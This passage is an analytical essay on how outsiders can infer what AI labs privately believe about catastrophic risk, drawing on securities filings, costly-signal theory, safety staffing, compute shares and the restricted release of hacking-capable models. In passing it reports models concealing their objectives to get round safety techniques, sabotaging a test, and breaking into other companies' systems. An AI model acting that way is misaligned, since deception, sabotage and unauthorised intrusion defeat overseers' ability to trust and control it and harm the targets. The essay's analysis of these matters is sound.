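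Consumer-protection law depends less on what the speaker believes. Under the policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. It also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a lab that advertised its model as safe for children without testing it could be breaking the law even if it believed the claim.

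In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The decision to open an inquiry is only weak evidence that either company misled anyone.

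Subpoenas are among the few ways to find out what a lab's leaders privately believe. If leaders read a memo calling a flaw serious and then told customers it was trivial, the memo would be far better evidence than any comparison of press releases. But the public usually sees such documents only if a case goes to court. Staff who expect subpoenas may also put fewer of their doubts in writing, which would make later records look more confident than the staff were.

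### What a stock-market filing reveals

Section 11 is stricter than the other two laws in one respect, because buyers of shares can sue without showing that the company meant to deceive them. They can sue if the company's registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out a fact that the law requires. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

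Private belief matters again when the statement is an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. A lab that wrote "we believe our monitoring is effective" could be liable if it didn't believe this, or if it did but left out that its own engineers had reported large gaps.

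Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026. Its risk factors section, which lists what could hurt an investment, runs to 69,800 words. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares this with 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for Quantinuum. Quantinuum makes quantum computers, so its high count is a reason to doubt that length measures fear. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, against 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI.

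Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, Anthropic also admits that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It adds that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

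The word "could" in a risk factor can describe a 25% chance or a 0.1% chance. The company's leaders have been more definite elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Ortutay recalls his September warning that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. The August risk report called catastrophic risk low. These statements are compatible because the risk report is about particular models over a short period, Amodei's estimate is about AI in general, and the filing is about harm to shareholders.

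Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot" and treats alignment problems as ordinary business difficulties. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of stock-market listings. Both can be right, since Mills compares Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz compares it with its own essays. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little there about risks to everyone else. This is partly an objection to the type of document, because securities rules require companies to disclose the factors that make an investment risky.

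Lawyers' drafting habits would produce much the same text whatever Amodei believed, so the softer tone is weak evidence of a strategic reading aimed at investors. The warnings are also weak evidence that he is worried, because the law punishes a company far more readily for leaving out a risk than for exaggerating one. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), a would-be investor complained that an overly gloomy prospectus had put it off buying shares, and the Supreme Court ruled that someone who hadn't bought or sold any couldn't sue under the main anti-fraud rule. A buyer who loses money on a risk the company never mentioned has a much better case.

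Suppose Anthropic's lawyers would include a warning about extinction in the filing 95% of the time if its leaders believed in the danger and 80% of the time if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, and an outsider who was 50% confident that the leaders believed in the danger would move to 54%. The 80% figure has to be high because Amodei had talked about extinction for years, so omitting the warning would have risked a lawsuit whatever he privately thought.

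Specific reassurances in a filing deserve more weight than the warnings that made the headlines, because buyers can sue most easily over a false reassurance. Mills reports that Anthropic, discussing the four break-ins, told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. If the company had such evidence when the registration took effect, it would be exposed to a claim under section 11. But the value of the reassurance depends on how thorough the search was, and Anthropic's first search had missed one of the four incidents.

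## What a costly choice reveals about belief

Anthropic warned investors about existential risk from AI in the same document that offered them shares in a company building it. Many people give the offer more weight than the warning, because conduct is harder to fake than words. Economists call this *revealed preference*, or inferring what someone wants or believes from what they give up something to choose. But a lab's decision to build depends on both its beliefs and its preferences, and an outsider sees only the decision.

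### One choice fits many beliefs

Suppose someone takes an umbrella on a walk. If they are wearing a new suit, getting soaked would be 20 times as bad as carrying the umbrella, so they take it if they think the chance of rain is above 5%. If they are wearing old clothes, getting soaked would be only twice as bad, so they take it only if they think the chance is above 50%. An observer who doesn't know how much the walker minds getting wet therefore learns little about how likely the walker thinks rain is.

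Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that someone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had a single set of probabilities. But recovering those probabilities takes many choices. An observer could let the walker choose between $100 if it rains and $100 if a ball drawn from an urn with 30 red balls in 100 turns out red. If the walker chooses the rain bet, their probability of rain is above 30%, and repeating the offer with different numbers of red balls narrows it down. Because both bets pay the same prize, the walker's taste for money doesn't affect the choice.

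A lab deciding whether to build never faces a choice between two simple bets. Inferring belief from bets also fails for human extinction, because a bet that pays out only when everyone is dead is worthless however likely extinction is.

In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued for asking people for their probabilities directly and analysing the answers together with their choices. Economists had often assumed that they knew what people expected and then inferred preferences from choices, so a wrong assumption about expectations led to wrong conclusions about preferences. Manski's advice is good for studying students or pensioners, who usually have little reason to mislead a survey. A lab's chief executive may have more reason to mislead, and a probability given in public is still cheap talk.

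### "If they believed it, they would stop"

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which charges that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. The statement appeared a day before Anthropic's shares were to start trading, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). The center also charged that Anthropic pitches self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning about it.

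The contrast between words and conduct is real, but Anthropic's leaders could still believe every word of the warning. Constantin quotes a statement by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, that the signatories disagree on almost everything but are all alarmed by any company that persuades itself that "its own dominance is the greater good". That sounds more like motivated belief than lying. The signatories range from the founder of PauseAI US to the founder of e/acc, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. They are unlikely to agree on how dangerous AI is, so their signatures are poor evidence about whether Anthropic's leaders think it is dangerous.

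Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, addressed the blunter argument that people who truly believed AI could kill everyone would not still be building it. He wrote that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express this fear in private, and that it is not a marketing stunt. In his account, many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic have but believe they must build AI themselves because no one else will act responsibly. As a critic of the labs, Coxon had little reason to defend their sincerity, although the claim that the builders are frightened does help his case for a slowdown.

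### The reply that rivals would build anyway

An example with invented numbers shows when this reply works. A lab values its own success at 10, a rival's success at 4, a catastrophe at −100 and nobody building at 0. It puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it builds and at 25% if a rival does. The expected value of building is therefore 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.

If the lab stops and a rival builds, the outcome scores 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 100 = −22. With a 95% chance that a rival builds anyway, stopping scores 0.95 × −22 = −20.9. Both options are dreadful, but building is the less dreadful one, so the frightened lab builds. With only a 30% chance of a rival building, stopping scores −6.6 and the lab stops. (The example assumes that a lab that builds gets there first, and that its decision doesn't affect what rivals do.)

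A much calmer lab might put both risks at 2%:

| Lab's view of catastrophe | Chance a rival builds anyway | Score for building | Score for stopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (25% if a rival builds) | 95% | −12 | −20.9 | Build |
| 20% (25% if a rival builds) | 30% | −12 | −6.6 | Stop |
| 2% either way | 95% | 7.8 | 1.8 | Build |
| 2% either way | 30% | 7.8 | 0.6 | Build |

When a rival is nearly certain to build, a lab that puts the risk at 2% and a lab that puts it at 20% will both race, so an outsider can't tell from the decision which estimate a lab holds. A lab that thought its own model exactly as dangerous as a rival's would race at any risk up to about 55%. When rivals would probably hold back, the decision is informative, because the lab with the 2% estimate builds and the one with the 20% estimate doesn't.

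Choosing to build doesn't reveal the lab's motive either. If the frightened lab had no selfish stake and valued its own success at 4, the same as a rival's, it would still build at 95% (−16.8 against −20.9), because it thinks it would be more careful. A lab with the selfish stake but no safety advantage, with both risks at 20%, would also build (−12 against about −16), and only a lab with neither the stake nor the advantage would stop.

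In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then continue. The racing is visible, but a lab that never intended to pause would have raced in the same way. CA23 also expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time for the pause.

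### When the belief about rivals is convenient

The frightened lab builds only if it thinks a rival is more than about 55% likely to build. Its leaders may have reached their estimate of 95% by studying their competitors closely, or because it justifies what they already wanted to do. Their assumption that they would be more careful than a rival is also flattering. An outsider who accepts that the lab's fear is sincere should still ask how its leaders came to hold these other two beliefs.

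The belief can also be partly self-fulfilling. In December 2026, Shaya Zarkesh, who had led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, wrote an open letter to his former colleagues. He argued that Anthropic's conviction that only it can be trusted to build safe AI had sped up the race it was meant to slow and made cooperation between labs harder (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*).

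His point can reverse the answer in the example. Suppose that joining the race gives the lab an even chance of winning it, and that the added haste raises both risks by five percentage points. Building then scores about −22.4, which is worse than the −20.9 for stopping. So the argument that rivals would build anyway works only if the lab's own entry doesn't make the race much more dangerous. Amodei believes that Anthropic's entry does nearly the opposite. In a reply to a critic, reproduced by Mowshowitz, he wrote that Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier raises standards across the industry by showing how to build responsibly. Both effects could be real, and the decision to build doesn't show which is larger.

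Beliefs about rivals are easier to check than beliefs about catastrophe, because outsiders can see whether competitors offer to slow down and whether a lab changes its forecast when they do. Coxon thinks incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face have made it more viable for US labs to agree to control the pace of development. If a lab kept its forecast at 95% whatever its rivals offered, it would seem to be holding that forecast for strategic reasons, although it might simply distrust the offers.

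Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, suggests a better test than whether a lab stops. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted as So8res, he is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than your competitors, but he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything they can to change the circumstances.

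In the example, that means reducing the chance that a rival builds, perhaps through an agreement that binds the lab to stop and cuts that chance from 95% to 30%. Signing would raise the frightened lab's score from −12 to −6.6 and lower the calm lab's from 7.8 to 0.6. Willingness to sign would therefore distinguish the two labs, which racing could not do.

Calling for such an agreement is much weaker evidence than signing one. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic's call for a slowdown in June 2026 depended on its global peers agreeing and on someone being able to enforce it. A frightened lab could sensibly set those conditions, but the calm lab could also make the call with little to lose. If it thought the agreement had a 2% chance of happening, it would lose only about 0.14 on average by calling for it, and a little good publicity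 would more than make up for that.

### When a signal separates the sincere from the insincere

The agreement works as a signal because it costs the calm lab more than the frightened one. In general, a signal separates sincere labs from insincere ones if

cost to the sincere lab < benefit of being believed < cost to the insincere lab

An act that requires no sacrifice can't show whether a lab is sincere. As Yarhi-Milo explains in discussing how states judge each other's intentions, benign and malign actors could do it equally well. An act that requires a large sacrifice also fails to distinguish sincere labs from strategic ones if both would give up the same amount and gain equally from being believed.

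Say that delaying a launch would cost any lab $800 million in sales. A lab that believes its model may be dangerous also expects the delay to prevent harm that it values at $500 million, so its net cost is $300 million. A lab that sees no danger bears the full $800 million. What the delay reveals depends on how much a reputation for caution is worth:

- At $600 million, only the worried lab delays, and outsiders can trust the signal.
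- At $1 billion, perhaps because a stock listing is near, both labs delay and outsiders learn nothing.
- At $200 million, neither delays, and anyone who takes the worried lab's launch as proof that it feels no worry is wrong.

The last case may be common. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that some signals of good intent require no real change in behaviour, and that those that do may be incompatible with competitive success. If labs that send the more demanding signals tend to fall behind, the labs still at the frontier will look less worried than the people who founded them.

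Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties that also apply to labs. First, a pledge must cost more to break than even a highly aggressive actor would gain by breaking it, or that actor will feign restraint until it has the advantage. If powerful AI is worth trillions, very little that a lab can pledge today is costly enough. Second, a pledge that is sincere when leaders make it may mean little after new leaders arrive or the same leaders want different things.

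### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this theory to AI. It sorts costly signals into four kinds by when the sender incurs the cost.

| Kind | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
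| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, as the commitment continues | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but its later actions can offset them | Investment in more interpretable models |

Tying hands is the least burdensome signal for a lab that keeps its promise, and it works only if breaking the promise hurts the lab. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its self-imposed rules for developing more dangerous models, included commitments to pause unilaterally if necessary until the company dropped them in February 2026. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The main penalty so far has been criticism, including the MisAnthropic Statement. Outsiders who assumed that breaking the original pledge would do Anthropic serious harm probably gave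 the pledge too much weight.

Sunk costs can't be recovered, so they don't discourage a lab from changing course later. They are evidence of sincerity only if an insincere lab would have refused to spend the money, which becomes harder to believe as labs get richer. Installment costs, which a lab pays over time, have the advantage that outsiders can notice when the payments stop.

Reducible costs, which a lab can later earn back, help distinguish sincere labs from insincere ones if only a sincere lab would take the steps needed to recover the money. Interpretability research might repay a lab that uses it to catch dangerous behaviour, but it might also repay a lab that only wants a more reliable product. In that case, funding the research is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems.

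In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, the political scientist Kai Quek (2020) added installment and reducible costs to the two kinds that scholars of international relations already recognized, and tested all four in experiments. Each could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. It would be useful to know whether that holds for companies, which have to consider lawyers and investors.

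### The delayed release of Claude

One of CSET's case studies examined Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude followed in March 2023. According to the CSET report, the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur, as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. The report classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue.

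That is a reasonable interpretation, but a lab might also delay a chatbot because it lacks the computing power or staff to run a popular product, or because it doesn't expect many customers. A sacrifice is good evidence of what a lab believes only to the extent that the lab expected it to hurt, and Anthropic may not have known how much it was giving up, because few people knew before ChatGPT how much money a chatbot could make.

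Helen Toner co-wrote the report while she sat on OpenAI's board, and it praised a rival while criticizing the hype around ChatGPT. Al-Sibai recounts in *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman* that Altman reprimanded her in an email that the New York Times saw. He wrote that the paper put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation, and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended it as an academic policy paper. Altman had a point about how much weight a board member's criticism carries. People discount a company's criticism of its competitors, but a director who criticizes her own company and praises its competitor is saying something most directors would consider against their own interests.

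The dispute then turned to honesty. The Decoder, citing The New Yorker, reports that Altman approached other directors individually about replacing Toner, and that when they compared notes, they found he had falsely claimed that some of them supported her removal. He reportedly admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner later accused him of lying to the other directors, but also said the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him. So the paper was probably not the main reason he was fired.

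A nonprofit board with the power to fire the chief executive had looked like a strong way for OpenAI to bind itself. The board fired Altman in November 2023, but staff threatened to leave en masse, and he returned after four and a half days with a mostly new board that did not include Toner. In an article quoted by Hetzner, Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

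### Weighing a choice as evidence

An outsider can apply the likelihood ratio to a lab's conduct by comparing how likely a choice is from a lab that believes its public reading with how likely it is from one that doesn't. In the race example with a 95% chance of a rival building, a frightened lab and a calm one are equally likely to make the choice, so the ratio is one. For the delay of Claude, suppose a lab that sincerely feared a race had a 50% chance of holding back its chatbot, and a lab that only talked about the danger had a 20% chance, for ordinary business reasons. The ratio is then 2.5, and an outsider who began 50% confident that the lab was sincere would become 71% confident.

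The same question also applies to reassuring readings. Suppose a lab says that a model's sabotage of a test was an artefact, and then lets the model work on the lab's own code with little monitoring. If a lab that believed this would do so 60% of the time, and a lab that secretly thought the sabotage was real would do so 15% of the time, the ratio is 4 in favour of sincerity. Selling the model to customers would be weaker evidence of sincerity, since the customers would bear some of the harm and the lab would get the revenue.

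Inferring belief from many choices together takes some care. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed nine things that cast doubt on its commitment to safety, including its huge purchases of computing power. Amodei answered with a list of commercially costly acts, such as supporting state regulation when that was politically risky. Mowshowitz compares the lists and accepts that Amodei's examples came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. Amodei noted that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each example.

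Five independent acts with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds by 7.6. But if all five came from one decision to build a reputation for caution, together they would multiply the odds by little more than 1.5. Amodei and Calvin also each chose examples that suited their case. A fair count would have to include the costly things that a lab with Anthropic's stated beliefs would probably have done but Anthropic didn't, and those are much harder to list.

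## The record of hiring, spending and deployment

Amodei and Calvin each left out of their lists whatever hurt their case. Reviewing the record by type of decision makes such omissions harder, because a lab's flattering and awkward decisions then appear together. For each decision, an outsider needs to know what the lab gave up and how likely it was to make the same decision anyway, for reasons unrelated to fear of AI.

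### Safety staff

In a rough count for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) found about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had roughly 200 of them and xAI two or three, which would leave about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. These figures are taken from *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's commentary on the column.

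Those numbers depend on what counts as a safety job. Alignment researchers, people who try to break models before release, policy staff and people who ban abusive accounts could all reasonably be counted. If the four companies reclassified 200 existing content moderators as safety staff, the share would rise from 3.4% to 5.2% without anyone changing jobs.

Even an exact count of safety staff would need to be compared with the number a lab would employ if its leaders believed the opposite. A lab that privately saw no danger would still employ safety staff, because customers, courts and regulators expect it to. OpenAI's 200 are about equally likely whether or not its leaders see a danger. xAI's two or three are stronger evidence of what its leaders believe, because a lab that took the danger seriously would be unlikely to employ so few unless it thought safety research was useless.

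A safety team can also help a lab's business by attracting other staff. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety seemed to have drawn some top engineers, among them Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that it put "shiny products" first. If good engineers prefer a careful employer, a lab that cared only about beating its competitors would also fund a respected safety team.

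Job advertisements differ even less between the labs. In March 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that sales and related work had become the largest category of open roles at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Over a year it had grown from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's openings and from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's. Anthropic, which has the more worried reputation, had shifted slightly further towards sales, probably because its revenue was growing quickly. These shares may not match actual hiring, since one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none.

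### People who gave up equity

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would handle very advanced AI responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and the New York Times later reported that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He kept them because OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public that May. But he had expected to lose them when he refused, so his choice is evidence of what he believed.

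Former employees who had signed the exit papers risked losing money if they criticized OpenAI, so the scarcity of criticism from them before May 2024 was poor evidence that insiders were content.

Jacob Coxon gave up less certain wealth. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and that he still holds shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he worried about what pressure to race would do later, but that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. Someone who wanted to damage the company would probably not have volunteered that.

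These sacrifices are strong evidence about Kokotajlo and Coxon, but much weaker evidence about their employers, because some employee will resign whatever the leaders think. If each of a lab's 5,000 employees has a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning in public protest in a given year, the chance of at least one such resignation is over 99%.

A resignation matters more as testimony. Coxon made a sacrifice by resigning, so it is hard to dismiss his account of his bosses' private fears as publicity. But the sacrifice shows only that he believes his account, and four months is a short time to learn what a company's leaders think.

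The replies of people who stayed at Anthropic are better evidence of what the company believes. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, answered that Coxon was correct and that the company has no plan yet. That admission is hard to explain as marketing, particularly since it came a few weeks before the company published its share prospectus. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and notes that Amodei also published a plan to keep building. His reply is more ambiguous than Hubinger's, because by then Coxon's posts had millions of views and contradicting him would have made things worse.

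### Compute

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. The pledge was smaller than it sounds because the amount was fixed. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year. At that rate, 20% of the mid-2023 total would be less than 1% of the total three years later.

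Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised amount of compute. Leike, who led the team with co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote as he left that it had been struggling for compute. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

OpenAI gave up nothing by making the pledge, so outsiders could learn little from it. Its failure to keep the pledge is somewhat better evidence, because the lab had to choose between safety research and other uses of scarce chips. But ChatGPT's growth could plausibly explain the failure too, since serving its users took chips. The lab's leadership had also partly changed since the pledge, because Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and lost his influence when Altman returned.

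Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how labs allocate compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well they oversee their AI agents.

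Six per cent may be a lot of money, even if it looks small for a company that warns of catastrophe. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went on research and development, safety's share would be about $300 million a quarter. The disclosure is also mild evidence of candour, because no law required it and readers are likely to compare the figure with OpenAI's old promise of 20%. But Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted as safety work.

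It isn't obvious how much compute a worried lab would give to safety, or where that compute would come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In one version, racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety, with most of the transfer early on, cuts this to 14%, which is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but they weaken the common inference that a lab isn't worried if it leaves capability research alone. If such a lab raised safety spending, it might be doing what a worried lab should do, and the evidence of its worry would be slower service for customers.

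### What counts as safety spending

Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful and also makes it easier to sell. If safety research takes 6% of a lab's research compute and instruction training takes another 10%, the lab can honestly report safety's share as either 6% or 16%. Similarly, safety teams use tests of hacking ability to spot danger, and engineers use the same tests to check whether their latest methods worked.

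Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that labs log every computing job, recording who ran it, on which model and with what data, and then publish the split between capability research and everything else. They argue that the basic version would leave too many loopholes, but that stricter auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if labs tried hard to cheat. An error that size would easily distinguish a lab that spends 66% of its compute on capability research from one that has cut this to 20%, the two examples they use. It might still be too large to check a safety share as small as the one Anthropic reported.

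Safety spending can also be something a lab has to keep paying. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 and said that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute a job needs, which makes it about a sixth of the total for monitored jobs. But OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems the month before, and even a lab with no fear of catastrophe would have reason to take these steps to avoid being sued over a second break-in. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, saw no need to pause.

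Published research is easier to measure than computing power, but it raises the same problem. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis from January 2026, found a clear downward trend in the safety share of Anthropic's publications and a slight rise at Google DeepMind. Its author suggests that Anthropic may not have cut safety research, and that the share may have fallen because the people who build products such as Claude Code began to publish more.

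### Lobbying and elections

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch an opposing group, Leading the Future, in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It wants one light national framework instead of separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind a state bill on frontier AI safety. Brockman gave his own money, so the donation is better evidence of his views than of OpenAI's.

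Both sides spent in line with their public positions on regulation. OpenAI had said that it preferred national rules to a patchwork of state ones, although in 2023 Altman had told the Senate that he supported licensing for the most powerful models. Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53. Its donation makes it less plausible that Anthropic calls for regulation in public while hoping that none arrives. But the donation doesn't show why Anthropic wants regulation, since a lab would fund the same candidates whether it feared AI or hoped to burden its rivals. The donation was also small relative to Anthropic's revenue, equal to about half a day's worth at the $14 billion annual rate the company reported that month.

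Ordinary lobbying totals are less informative, because federal filings list the bills a company discussed but not necessarily which side it took. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, often on opposite sides of the same issues.

### Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

On April 7, 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and declined to put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies and to more than 40 other organizations, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so they could repair their software first. On April 21 Altman dismissed this as "fear-based marketing". On April 30 OpenAI said it would restrict its own GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders.

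By then, government testers had examined models from both labs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts and beat Mythos on a range of shorter exercises.

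The difference between three successes and two is not meaningful, because two models that each succeeded a quarter of the time would differ by at least one success in ten runs each about 79% of the time. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and solved a second that no earlier model had solved. But when Altman and Anthropic disagreed in April, their best models were about equally capable.

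The test results were consistent with both an alarmed and a calmer reading. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. Even so, the independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction on the day Anthropic announced it. Someone with no obvious stake found the restriction sensible, so Anthropic's leaders could have reached the same view without a marketing motive.

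OpenAI announced its restriction nine days after Altman's criticism, but it was already restricting such models before he spoke. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), dated April 14, limited an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security firms, organizations and researchers. It also said that models trained to be more permissive about security work need tighter controls. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a note on a TIME article from April 24, names OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind as another restricted model. Altman may have thought the danger exaggerated until the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, since the institute published its results on April 30, the day OpenAI announced the restriction. But that decision continued an existing policy, and there is little sign that anyone's belief had changed.

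The April 14 post gives more support to the idea that the criticism was insincere. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.4's hacking ability as "high" and was checking the identity of people who wanted its most permissive version, so Altman presumably knew that Anthropic's worry had substance. He also had a commercial reason to belittle a rival's launch. Still, "fear-based marketing" refers to how Anthropic promoted Mythos, and he could have sincerely thought the launch was overblown even if he considered the model dangerous.

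The charge of hypocrisy also depends on comparing the wrong two models. OpenAI explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only more willing to help with security work. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the general public in late April, with stricter safeguards. Ordinary customers could therefore use the model that nearly matched Mythos in the UK test, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos from them entirely.

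A real difference over access explains these facts best. On April 14, before the quarrel, OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reported that about 40 organizations had access to Mythos and described OpenAI's approach as the more open of the two labs'. A rough calculation shows how strong this evidence might be. It assumes that the chance of seeing OpenAI's policy before and after the remark was 60% if the labs really differed over access, 30% if the criticism was insincere and 5% if Altman changed his mind. If the three explanations were equally likely at the start, their probabilities would become 63%, 32% and 5%.

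Altman may sincerely favour wide access and still have chosen an unfair phrase because it would hurt a competitor. His preference could also be a motivated belief, since wide access benefits a company with as many customers as OpenAI.

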